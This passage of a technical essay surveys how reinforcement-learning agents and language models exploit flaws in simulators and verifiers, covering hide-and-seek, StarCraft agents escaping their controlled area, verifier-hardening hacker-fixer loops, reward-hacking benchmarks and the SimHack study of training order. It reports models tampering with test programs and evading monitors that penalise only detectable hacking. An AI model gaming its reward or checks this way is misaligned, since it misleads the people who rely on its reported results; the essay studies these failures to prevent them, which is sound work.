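A variant of the game comes closer to measuring what happens when designers discourage a behaviour without making it impossible. Baker and colleagues scattered food in the middle of an arena and rewarded the hiders for keeping the seekers away from it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes.

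The team tried this game with different penalties for hiders that went near the outer wall. The trick appeared after about 35 billion samples of experience with no penalty, about 70 billion with a penalty only after the preparation phase, and about 140 billion with a penalty throughout. In that last case, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance.

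Each stricter penalty doubled the training needed to learn the trick, but none prevented it. The researchers had meant the penalty to keep the hiders near the food, so this was not a fair test of repair. A real repair would have made frozen seekers impossible to push, which would presumably have stopped the trick. Still, this is one of the few published cases from a simulated physical world that show how much extra training an obstacle required.

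### The StarCraft agents

A second case seems to show the same pattern, although its history is less clear. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), teams of learning agents fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, controls the enemy.

Dharna and colleagues collected two stories from the researchers. In one, the agents earned reward for damaging enemies, including their shields. Some units regain their shields when nobody attacks them, so the agents learned to wait for the shields to recover and then strip them again. In the published reward, each point of damage earns one point and a victory earns 200. If an enemy regained 50 points of shield each time, four rounds of this would earn as much as winning.

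In the other exploit, the agents learned to run out of the area where the learning program controlled them. The game then handed their units to its built-in AI, which was fairly competent and fought the battle for them. The reward went up, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the agents play.

Dharna and colleagues describe the agents breaking out of the controlled area after the team had patched the shield exploit. But they also include the recollection of Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, that the breakout happened in the first experiments, before the team used reward shaping. Shaping means rewarding intermediate steps such as damage, and without it the agents would have had no reason to farm shields. The breakout therefore probably came first. The original paper mentions neither exploit, so it can't be used to confirm the order.

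The order matters because people cite cases like this to show that patching one flaw leads the agent to exploit another. If the breakout came first, the shield patch can't have caused it. The agents would have found two separate flaws under two different rewards.

The team stopped the breakout by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Idle units in StarCraft II normally return fire without orders. As a related precaution, Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the agents' side so that the agents had to learn to fight. Both changes are simple, and neither depends on how capable the agents are.

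### Why repair might never finish, and why that might not matter

Training favours whatever earns the most reward, so when a patch removes one exploit, the next most rewarding one takes its place. With more episodes or a more capable learner, agents will also reach parts of the simulator that earlier agents never reached. Repairs can introduce new faults too, as when careful contact modelling overflowed a graphics processor's buffer.

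Supporters of repair reply that an engine can be imperfect as long as no remaining exploit is worth the trouble of finding. Any one task involves a limited set of bodies and movements, so the number of serious faults should be limited too, and each repair permanently removes one. Designers fix the common faults first, and the remaining ones become steadily harder to reach.

Some arithmetic shows how far that reply goes. Suppose a simulator has K faults, and a testing agent triggers fault i with probability pᵢ in each episode. The team runs n test episodes and repairs every fault it meets. On average, the chance that the next episode triggers an unrepaired fault is at most

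Σᵢ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ≤ K/(e·n)

where e is about 2.72. Common faults contribute little because the team has almost certainly repaired them, and very rare ones contribute little because they hardly ever occur. The worst are those that occur about once in n episodes. With 100 faults and ten million test episodes, the limit is about four in a million.

Training for another ten million episodes could still trigger unrepaired faults about 37 times, and training may reinforce an exploit after a single success. To be sure of bringing the expected number of triggers below one, the team would have to test for about 37 times as long as it trains. Both figures assume the worst case, in which every fault has the rarity that causes the most triggers in training.

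The calculation also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, which was not true in hide-and-seek. The chance of box surfing was close to zero for hundreds of millions of episodes, then rose because the opponents had changed. A more capable learner may also do things that the testing agent would never have done in any number of episodes. Some errors also don't belong on a list of K faults. Every step has some integration error, so a team can only reduce it until it is too small to be worth exploiting.

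Baker and colleagues called the strategies in their arena inherently bounded and thought the agents would probably not go beyond the six they had seen. They may well be right, but they had earlier thought the agents would probably not go beyond the fourth.

An experiment could distinguish between the two views. A team would repair one simulator in rounds. After each round, it would train agents from scratch, ranging from short runs of a small network to long runs of the strongest learner available, and record how many episodes passed before the agents came to rely on an exploit. If repair converges, that number should rise until even the strongest learner finishes training without an exploit. If it doesn't, strong learners will keep finding new exploits about as quickly as before, even when weak learners find none.

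An easier clue to obtain is the number of faults that testing has triggered exactly once. Dividing this number by the number of test episodes gives the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next episode will reveal a new fault. The estimate applies only to agents that behave like the tester.

Nobody seems to have run the full experiment on a physics engine. The closest measurements come from software tasks for language models, so they apply only by analogy. In those tasks, the verifier plays the engine's role. It is a program that checks the model's work and assigns the reward. Like an engine, it may contain errors that let a model earn reward without doing the task.

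### Attackers and fixers

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) automates the repair of verifiers. One language model, the hacker, tries to earn the reward without doing the task. Another, the fixer, patches the verifier against any exploits the hacker finds. A solver then checks that legitimate solutions still pass, and the cycle repeats. The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, and the team then had stronger models attack the repaired verifiers.

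How well repair worked depended on the tasks. KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast programs for graphics processors, uses one verifier for all of them. Before repair, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its attacks on this verifier and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%; afterwards, both failed every time. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line jobs, each with its own tests, Gemini's success rate fell from 39% to 17%. When the team told Gemini about published exploits, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

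This difference may be good news for repairing physics engines, since many tasks share the same engine. On KernelBench, fixes found on one task spread to the others, and the final verifier for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Flaws in individual scenes are more like those in Terminal Bench, where much of the work has to start again for every task. But these are only two benchmarks, and they differ in other ways.

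An experiment with a simpler loop shows that a verifier can remain exploitable after the tester stops finding faults. Here the hacker couldn't read the verifier's code, and fixes didn't spread between tasks. The hacker stopped finding exploits after two rounds, so the loop classified the verifier as robust. Gemini 3.1 Pro still beat it in 20% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%, the same as before any repair.

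In the full version, the weak hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, even though the stronger models' test attacks had all failed from round 8 onwards. A tester's success is therefore an unreliable guide to whether repair is finished, because it can fall to zero while serious faults remain, or continue after the repairs are good enough for the agents that matter.

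Repair also made it harder for honest work to succeed. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the final verifier at first rejected every honest solution from the two stronger models, because the loop had checked its patches against a single reference solution that didn't use a common way of submitting work. After the team loosened the checks, honest work passed again and the attacks still failed. When they loosened the round 5 verifier in the same way, Gemini's attacks succeeded 61% of the time. Limiting the separation speed in PhysX prevented ejections but also made an honest task harder.

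### Do defences built by a weaker model hold?

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved the loop and tested it with newer models. They first moved each verifier into a separate workspace that the agent couldn't alter. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then spent up to 15 rounds attacking and repairing the verifiers for 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows how a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did at each stage.

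| Stage | Attacks that succeeded, code hidden | Attacks that succeeded, code visible | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate workspace only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

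The defences held up fairly well when Opus 5 couldn't see the verifier's code and poorly when it could. Later rounds of repair also helped less. With the code hidden, the first two rounds cut the success rate by almost 12 percentage points and the last five by less than one. With the code visible, the last five rounds still cut it by about four points, so the repairs were still helping.

It isn't obvious which column is the better guide to a physics engine. A walking policy can't read the engine's code, which favours the first column. But Opus 5 had only three attempts at each task, while a policy in training gets millions and improves as it goes. Those attempts may reveal as much about a flaw as reading the code would.

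Zeng and colleagues also compared their loop with a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks collected in advance. When Opus 5 could see the code, it beat the single-repair version in 72.5% of attempts and the full-loop version in 63.1%. On one task, the hacker found a new way around each successive repair, but the final verifier withstood all three of Opus 5's attacks. The verifier repaired only once failed against all three.

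Other task collections showed a pattern similar to Terminal Bench's. On 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5 never found an exploit after the repairs when the code was hidden, but it found one in 81% of attempts when it could read the code. Across all the task collections, Opus 5 had initially found exploits in 295 tasks without seeing the code. After repair, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of those tasks and succeeded at least once on the other 94.

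Zhong and colleagues give two reasons why a loop of this kind may never eliminate every exploit. It can repair only what its hacker discovers, and some tasks leave no evidence from which any verifier could tell honest work from cheating. A physics engine can have the second problem too. If a reconstructed scene doesn't record an object's mass, improving the contact solver won't supply it.

### Fewer exploits at almost no cost

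Simple precautions can prevent many exploits before anyone looks for individual ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 language models multi-step office and programming tasks in which shortcuts were available but nobody had asked the models to cheat. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8% after Thaman restricted which files the models could read, protected the grading program, checked intermediate steps and randomized some intermediate results. The models completed 82.8% of the tasks, compared with 83.2% before, a difference well within chance.

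The most effective single measure cut exploits by about 42%, while all four together cut them by 88%. All 13 models exploited more on harder versions of the tasks, even though the available shortcuts stayed the same. The exploit rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and two Claude models that had never exploited the standard tasks exploited the harder ones in 1 to 2% of runs. The Claude increases are too small to be reliable on their own, but they match the pattern in the other models. Thaman suggests that an exploit becomes attractive when the honest route gets long enough, and expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless designers keep updating it as models improve.

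This could easily apply to simulators. A gap between two shelves may be harmless when the robot only has to make an easy reach, but become the best route when the task requires a difficult one. A team that has tested its simulator only on easy tasks should expect to find more flaws when the tasks get harder.

None of these experiments trained the models in the repaired settings. The models made a few attempts with fixed abilities, whereas reinforcement learning would have strengthened every exploit that worked. Zeng and colleagues list such training as future work. The results so far show that repair can greatly reduce the exploits a capable agent finds in a few tries, which is easier than preventing exploits throughout a long training run.

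### Repair only where policies go

In 2026, researchers working on policy-aware simulator learning proposed a less demanding goal, which is to make a simulator accurate only in the states that trained policies will reach. Flaws elsewhere can be left unrepaired.

A short argument shows why this is reasonable. Take one finished policy and run it in two worlds, the simulator and the world that its designers intended, with the same random events in both. The two runs are identical until the policy reaches a step that the simulator gets wrong. Let N be the average number of such steps per episode in the simulator, and G the largest possible difference in total reward between two episodes. The chance that the runs ever separate is at most N, and when they do, their rewards can differ by at most G. So

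|average reward in the simulator − average reward in the intended world| ≤ G · N

A policy that encounters a fault once in a thousand episodes can gain at most a thousandth of G from it, however absurd the fault is. Faults that the policy never encounters add nothing to the formula. Every engine is slightly wrong at every step, so a team has to decide how large an error must be to count as a fault, and this makes the formula only approximate.

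Nobody knows in advance which situations training will lead a policy into. After 300 million episodes of hide-and-seek, a check of every situation the seekers had reached would have found little wrong with the movement rule, but 80 million episodes later they were exploiting it to surf on boxes. The team therefore has to train a policy, record the situations it reaches, compare them with reality or a more accurate engine, repair what is wrong, and train again. It can stop when a newly trained policy spends almost no time in situations where the simulator is wrong.

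Learned simulators show what can go wrong when a team checks only the situations that earlier policies visited. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent had to survive monsters that throw fireballs. It learned to move so that the simulated monsters never shot, and when a fireball did begin to form, it moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits situations unlike those in the training data, where the network's predictions are wrong. An engineer who compared the imitation only with recordings of ordinary play could have found it adequate.

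The rule also misses flaws that keep a policy away from something useful, such as a drawer handle with a filled-in loop. A record of where policies go won't reveal these flaws, and the formula still holds for each policy because its score is accurate. To find them, somebody has to check whether the simulator would allow what people or real robots do.

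## Does staged training prevent exploitation or only delay it?

Most training schedules end in the same simulator the agent would have used without a schedule. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), for example, the agent first practises the end of a difficult video game, starting from points in a recorded demonstration. The starting point then moves back in steps to the beginning of the game. By the last stage, the agent plays the whole game with its original rules and any faults in the program that runs it.

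The best policy is the one that earns the highest average reward in the last stage, and which policy that is depends only on the physics, tasks and reward of that stage. In the earlier example of a robot that earns 10 points for walking and 20 for expert jittering, jittering is the better policy, even for an agent that spent its first million episodes learning to walk. A schedule can change only the path that training takes. *Curriculum Learning for Cumulative Return Maximization* (2019) similarly describes the purpose of a curriculum as giving the agent knowledge from earlier tasks that shapes how it explores the final ones.

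A schedule can therefore prevent exploitation only if training never reaches the best policy, which is quite possible because training often ends far from it. Whether it does depends on how likely an agent on a good path is to leave it, and how that chance grows as training continues.

### Changing the last stage or stopping before the exploit

Delaying exploitation is enough if the agent learns to do the task well enough before it finds the flaw, because the team can then stop training. But the team has to detect when exploitation begins to know whether it stopped in time.

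The last stage can also keep the flaw out of reach, for example with a wall around a badly modelled corner or a permanent limit on the agent's speed. This changes J, so the exploit may no longer be part of the best policy. But it is a repair to the simulated world, and like any other repair it can fail if a stronger agent gets round it.

A permanent penalty changes J too. Suppose an exploit earns G points more than the intended behaviour, and a detector catches a share q of exploits and subtracts c points each time. The exploit stops paying only when

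q · c > G

If the exploit earns 10 extra points and the detector catches half of all cases, the penalty has to exceed 20 to deter it. No penalty is large enough to deter a version that the detector never catches. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports this pattern in reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. Penalties minimized the hacking that a monitor could detect but left high rates of the kind it couldn't. The paper instead proposes confining what the agent learns from flagged episodes to a removable part of the network, then deleting that part after training.

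### How long a rare exploit stays hidden

For a schedule that ends in the flawed simulator with its original reward, a simple model shows what delay means. If an agent tries the exploit with probability p in each episode, the chance that it has tried it at least once after N episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance of trying the exploit per episode | After 10⁵ episodes | After 10⁷ episodes | After 10⁹ episodes |
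|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million (10⁻⁶) | 10% | over 99.99% | almost certain |
| one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 0.1% | 10% | over 99.99% |

Making the exploit a hundred times rarer moves every figure one column to the right. Training still reaches the same odds, but it takes a hundred times as long.

These episode counts are not large by current standards. Bora trained the simulated humanoid on a single laptop in about 14 hours, running 2,048 copies at once. The run took some 660 million control steps, or about 660,000 full-length episodes. Over that many episodes, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per episode has a roughly even chance of turning up at least once.

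The picture changes if the agent becomes less and less likely to try the exploit. Let p_t be the chance in episode t. The chance that the agent never tries it is the product of all the terms (1 − p_t), and for small p_t this is close to

exp(−Σ p_t)

If the agent's chances of trying the exploit add up to a finite sum, it may never try it, however long training lasts. If the sum grows without limit, the agent will eventually try it.

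For example, suppose the chance that the agent tries the exploit starts at one in 10,000 and shrinks by 0.1% with each episode, so that p_t = 10⁻⁴ × 0.999^t. Over all episodes, these chances sum to 10⁻⁴/(1 − 0.999), or 0.1, so staged training would prevent the exploit, rather than only delay it, in about 90% of runs.

Even a little remaining exploration can undo this result. Suppose it keeps p_t from ever falling below one in ten million, a level the example reaches after about 7,000 episodes. Another ten million episodes then add 1 to the sum, and the chance of never trying the exploit falls from 90% to about 33%. After a hundred million episodes, it is practically zero.

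### Whether learning algorithms can settle for good

A schedule's designer wants to know whether real learning algorithms make p_t shrink fast enough. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved relevant results for very simple problems, with a single situation and a fixed, positive reward for each action. They compared ordinary policy-gradient learning with a faster relative, natural policy gradient. They describe the faster method as the prototype of PPO, which SEED used for its game testers.

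Natural policy gradient keeps a score for each action, which rises by η · r/π when the agent tries that action, where r is the reward, π is the action's probability and η sets the speed of learning. Once the agent chooses one action almost every time, π is close to 1, so each try adds about η·r to that action's score and multiplies the probability of every alternative by about e^(−η·r). If η·r is 0.001, this factor is 0.999, as in the example above. The chances of trying an alternative then have a finite sum, so the agent may settle permanently on an action that isn't the best. Mei and colleagues proved that the agent has a positive probability of settling this way on any given action.

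Ordinary policy gradient raises an action's score by less as that action's probability approaches 1. The probability of the alternatives then falls roughly as 1/t after t updates. Because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, the agent keeps trying the alternatives often enough to find the best one eventually. Mei and colleagues show that any algorithm with no outside information about which action is best can learn faster than this only with some risk of settling on a worse one.

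Settling on a worse action counts as a failure in this research, but the designer of a flawed simulator would welcome it if the better action were an exploit. Some algorithms can therefore prevent exploitation permanently in mathematical theory, though nobody can rely on this for a robot. The proofs assume rewards without noise, and the basic algorithm doesn't subtract the agent's usual reward. Practical versions of PPO do subtract it, so a routine success adds little to the score. The chance of trying another action may then level off instead of shrinking towards zero.

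### What moves the odds during training

Exploration usually falls as an agent improves, but not always evenly. While Bora's humanoid was learning to lift a leg, the random variation in its target angles was about 6 degrees at the hips and 40 degrees at the ankles. Such an agent could nearly stop experimenting with its hips but still vary its ankles enough to find a flaw in the simulated contact between its feet and the ground.

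A clumsy attempt at jittering that earns 3 points is no longer an improvement once the agent earns 10 by walking. The p_t in the model should therefore be the chance of an attempt that outscores the agent's current behavior, and this chance falls as the agent gets better at the task.

The schedule can undo this protection. If the walker moves from flat ground to stairs and at first earns only 1 point, the same 3-point jitter becomes an improvement. Each move to a harder stage may briefly make old exploits attractive again. Raising the difficulty in small steps should reduce this problem, because the agent's reward drops less each time.

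Other changes increase p_t directly, including exploration bonuses like the one SEED gave its game testers. Running more copies of the simulator leaves the chance per episode unchanged but increases the number of episodes. If a schedule runs for a day without exploitation on 256 copies, it has been tested on 1/32 as many episodes as it would have been with 8,192.

New opponents can have the same effect as new tasks, as the late appearance of box surfing showed. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which simulated robots play tag in a tournament. The competition kept producing new movements such as lunging, dodging and diving. The reward doesn't require the robots to move naturally, and the paper acknowledges that some of the odder movements may exploit the simulator's contact model. If so, p_t was still rising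 late in training.

An agent may even start with a high p. *Countdown-Code* studies language models that can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. The models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of their initial training examples contained tampering. A robot schedule that begins with demonstrations recorded in the flawed simulator could likewise teach the agent an exploit before the later stages begin.

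### What SimHack found about the order of training

Deng and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on training order, studying two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on coding problems. They recorded 325 training runs across 33 combinations of model, problem order and settings, with more than 19 million attempts.

Each run contained a known loophole. In 305 of them, the model was told that a function called run_tests would evaluate its solution but wasn't shown the function, so it could write its own version that accepted anything. In the other 20 runs, the model could pass by memorizing the few examples printed in the problem. An attempt earned 0.5 points if the code ran and another 3 if it passed either the genuine tests or the flawed check. The team classified every attempt as correct, hacking or other, and defined onset as the first training step at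 which at least half the attempts were hacking.

Full runs are expensive, so the team built a small statistical model of training, called SimHack, to predict onset in advance. For each problem i, it keeps the probabilities S of the three outcomes. At each step, it draws a batch of attempts from those probabilities and updates them by

new Sᵢ ∝ αᵢ · Sᵢ + βᵢ

The factor α strengthens or weakens the model's existing tendencies on a problem. The term β carries over the effect of attempts on other problems, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Both α and β depend on the batch just drawn.

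The team fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the larger model's behaviour under eight combinations that weren't in those runs. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs to predict the median of five others of the same combination gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance.

Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose among possible problem orders and tested four hand-designed ones in real runs. They compared these with a random order and orders that put the easiest problems first, the most hackable first or the most hackable last. The selected orders delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average, so the models trained almost twice as long before it took over. Their rate of correct solutions before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

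Putting easy problems first brought onset earlier than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that hard problems then pile up late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the hacks. The reward calculation supports this. The training method compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem, using

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

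Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 is a hack. If the other 15 are correct, all 16 earn 3.5 points and the hack gets no advantage. If the other 15 run but fail, the hack's reward is √15 (about 3.9) standard deviations above the group average, and training strongly reinforces it. The second case is far more common on hard problems.

Onset also came earlier with more attempts per problem. If a model hacks once in a thousand attempts, a step with 256 attempts has a 23% chance of containing a hack, while one with 1,024 has a 64% chance. Since the team counted onset in steps, part of this effect comes from larger batches having more attempts per step. A fair comparison would also count how many attempts each run needed.

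Deng and colleagues don't report that any training order prevented the onset of hacking. Their scoring makes prevention hard to distinguish from delay, because they recorded the final step as the onset for any run in which hacking never reached 50%. An average delay can therefore include runs that never reached that threshold.

One combination, which used a random problem order and less than half the usual learning rate, probably avoided the onset of hacking through the end of training. Its reported errors are exactly zero, both for SimHack and for the comparison between real runs, as one would expect if every run had received the same final step as its score. If so, slower learning prevented the onset, rather than the order of the problems. Runs of the larger model lasted only about 193 steps on average, so hacking might still have taken over later.

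### How far the coding results apply to physics

Some of this should carry over to simulated robots, where the order of practice also determines what a rare exploit has to compete with. Learning an exploit in one scene may also affect behavior in others. If learning to throw one object makes an agent more likely to throw others, a designer could look for the few scenes that start the habit and postpone or remove them.

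Deng and colleagues kept the loophole in every problem throughout training and varied how often hacking would be rewarded at each point. A physics schedule might instead start training without the loophole, by limiting speed or softening contact. The study's results don't test that kind of protection.

The exploits also differ in how easy they are to find and how much reward they earn. A language model has seen a lot of code before training begins and can write a fake test at the first attempt, while an untrained walker may need thousands of attempts to turn a twitch into a useful way of moving. The walker therefore has more chance to become competent at the task first, which may protect it from learning the exploit. On the other hand, a hack in these runs earned no more than a correct solution, whereas a physics exploit may earn far more. In that case, the exploit would still earn more than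 doing the task perfectly.

### Exploits that grow from almost nothing

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows more clearly how starting frequency affects delay, because the researchers planted the exploit themselves. They asked a small language model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one particular word, with a separate 100-step run for each word.

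| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Tuesday" was about 49 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about nine times as long to spread. With 128 stories per step, it would have appeared about once every five steps from the start. Most of the wait was therefore the time training needed to amplify the word, and the discovery model leaves out that time. Rarity delays an exploit more when the exploit is so rare that most of the wait is for its first appearance.

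Prime Intellect concludes that no starting frequency is low enough to be safe. The data support this only for words that appeared at least occasionally. Training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, and a behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance might never occur in a run of this length.

In further runs, the model had to satisfy a list of writing rules while a secret reward encouraged the word "silver". The word spread fastest, in 38 steps, when the model earned credit only for satisfying every rule at once, which it almost never did. The word took 51 steps to spread when the model earned credit for satisfying any one rule, which it could do from the start. It took 77 steps when the model could steadily improve at seven of the rules.

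This complicates the idea that competence protects an agent, because a model that had nothing left to gain from the task was more open to the exploit than one that was still improving. That model lost little by writing "silver", though, because it could still follow the rules. A robot usually can't walk properly and jitter across the floor at the same time, so competence should protect it better than it protected the model. Exploits that add to ordinary behaviour, such as a small, regular push from a contact error during an otherwise normal step, are more dangerous.

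Exploitation doesn't always appear within a training run of practical length. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Across many training set-ups, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Deng and colleagues had little trouble getting smaller Qwen3 models to exploit other loopholes, probably because those loopholes were easier to find.

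Estimating p in advance would help a designer decide how long to train. EleutherAI tried this separately, using a statistical method that steers a model towards an exploit and then corrects for the steering. Early in training, its estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, so a designer who relied on them would expect exploits to take far longer to appear than they do. However, the way the estimates changed predicted which exploits would eventually emerge. The method still needs testing in actual reinforcement-learning runs.

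### What a clean stage leaves behind

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) switched the reward during training in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, which comes closer to a schedule with a clean stage. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. The model first improved at the real task, passing up to 49% of the complete tests around step 100. Hacking then took over. Its onset, defined as the first time the share of hacks reached 25% in two consecutive checks, came at about step 164, and the score on the complete tests fell to 12%.

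So the model became competent first, but it didn't stay competent. But a score of 49% is far from mastery, and a model that solved almost every problem would have had less to gain from the loopholes.

At step 180, the team gave one copy of the model the correct reward. The share of hacks fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. Judging by the model's behaviour alone, the hacking would have seemed almost gone by the end of this clean stage. But when the team brought the flawed tests back after 80 steps, hacking returned to the onset level in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

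The team also checked whether the model could recognize that fixed examples of hacked solutions were wrong, predict that the flawed tests would accept them, and explain why. It did nearly as well after the clean stage as before. The correct reward had stopped the model from using the exploit but had not removed its knowledge of it.

This suggests that a physics schedule needs a clean stage before the agent finds the flaw. If an agent learns to jitter in stage one, a second stage with accurate physics may suppress the jittering only until the flawed physics returns. Beigi and colleagues didn't run the order that matters most for prevention, in which a model starts with the correct reward and is then rewarded using the flawed tests, so their experiment can't show whether early clean training delays the first discovery of a flaw.

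### Sudden shifts as agents become more capable

A schedule that works for one agent may fail for a larger one, sometimes abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were the first to study this systematically. They built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents whose network parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and measured both the flawed reward and the one the designers wanted.

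In five of the nine cases, the more capable agents scored worse on the intended reward. In four of those, the drop came suddenly, as agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy. In one traffic task, agents controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the main traffic moving fast.

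Longer training had a similar effect. In one version of Riverraid, the intended reward at first rose along with the flawed one, then fell as training continued. An engineer who stopped at the peak would have had a good agent and no sign that further training would make it worse.

Most of these cases concern badly chosen rewards rather than simulator faults, but Riverraid also produced a simulator exploit. In a version that rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. Apart from this bug, larger networks did better on the intended reward in that version because they flew more skilfully, so greater capability doesn't always lead to exploitation.

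Results from later tests on language models are also mixed. Beigi and colleagues repeated their training with models of different sizes, and by the end the share of hacks was 8% with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% with 7 billion and 65% with 14 billion. There seems to be another threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion. In contrast, *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests and found that stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the best still scored higher on the visible tests.

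The two findings can both be right. A stronger model finds exploits more easily, but it also does the real task better and so needs them less. *SpecBench* compared finished models, whereas Beigi and colleagues kept training theirs in a setting with loopholes. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison on a set of tool-use tasks in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while a variant of the model with extra reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. It treats this as suggestive and warns against inferring a general effect of size from such figures, since the models also differ in other ways.

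The practical problem for a schedule is that exploitation can start without warning. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that compared a new agent's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and guessing would score 50%. A team that relies on stopping early would need a better detector, especially if it tuned its schedule on a small network and then trained a large one.

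### The experiment that would settle it

No study found so far trains agents both with and without a schedule in a physics simulator that has a known, exploitable flaw. *QuasiSim* (2024) compared both kinds of training but didn't measure exploits. Bora's humanoid was trained only with a schedule, in a simulator with no planted flaw.

A suitable test could build on Karl Sims's twitching swimmers. A team could create a simple swimmer in an engine that uses Euler's method and choose a time step that makes expert twitching earn about twice as much reward as proper swimming. The team would then know the flaw exactly and could adjust its size. To identify exploits, the team would replay each swimmer's movements with a much shorter time step and flag any swimmer that lost more than half its speed. Onset would be the point at which half of all episodes were exploits, the threshold Deng and colleagues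 used.

One group of agents would train on the full task from the start. Another would first learn to swim slowly to a target and then move to the full task. A third would practise the same tasks in random order, to show whether their order matters or only their variety. A fourth would follow the second group's schedule in an engine with an accurate integrator, which would show how well an agent can swim without exploiting flawed physics and how often the detector raises a false alarm.

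Agents must also be able to learn the task without the schedule. In *Simultaneous learning of state-to-state minimum-time planning and control* (2025), a simulated drone learned to fly to a goal only when its training followed a schedule. With a task like that, the unscheduled agents might avoid the exploit because they never learned to do anything, or use it because nothing else earned reward.

The team would also have to count episodes from both the start of training and the start of the last stage. An agent that spends half its training on slow swimming has little chance to twitch during that time, so it would start twitching later even if it had learned nothing useful from the schedule.

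Telling prevention from delay requires training well past the point at which unscheduled agents start to exploit, perhaps ten times as long. The team would plot −ln(F) against the number of episodes, where F is the share of runs that haven't yet found an exploit that increases reward. In the discovery model, −ln(F) equals the sum of the chances p_t. If the chance stays constant, the plot is a straight line, and a schedule that only delays the exploit gives a gentler slope. If the schedule prevents the exploit in some runs, the line levels off. Runs that end without a discovery should count as unfinished, because recording their final step as the discovery time would hide the difference.

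This test needs many runs, because even if 30 scheduled runs all finish without exploitation, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. The team should then repeat the test with larger networks, more exploration and more simulated copies, since a schedule that prevents exploitation only by a weak learner gives little protection.

A final check would start a few training episodes with a well-trained swimmer already twitching fast. If the swimmer then starts twitching in other episodes too, the schedule only kept it from finding the exploit. If it returns to ordinary strokes and keeps using them as training continues, its skill is preventing exploitation even after it has encountered the flaw.

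## Which approach carries over to new agents, tasks, engines and real robots

Teams often change their training set-up by replacing the network with a larger one, giving the robot another task, switching physics engines or moving the policy to a real robot. Each change affects repair and scheduling differently, so an approach that still works after one change may fail after another.

### New agents and new tasks

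Repair has a clear advantage when a new agent trains in the same simulator, because the correction applies to every later agent and needs no adjustment for a larger network or a longer run.

The designer of a schedule chooses the gates, stage lengths and starting difficulty to suit how fast a particular network learns and how many episodes the team can run. A faster learner may find the flaw during a stage that was too short for the old one to find it, so the schedule has to be retuned. Retuning doesn't always require full-scale runs, since SimHack predicted a larger language model's behaviour from a smaller one's.

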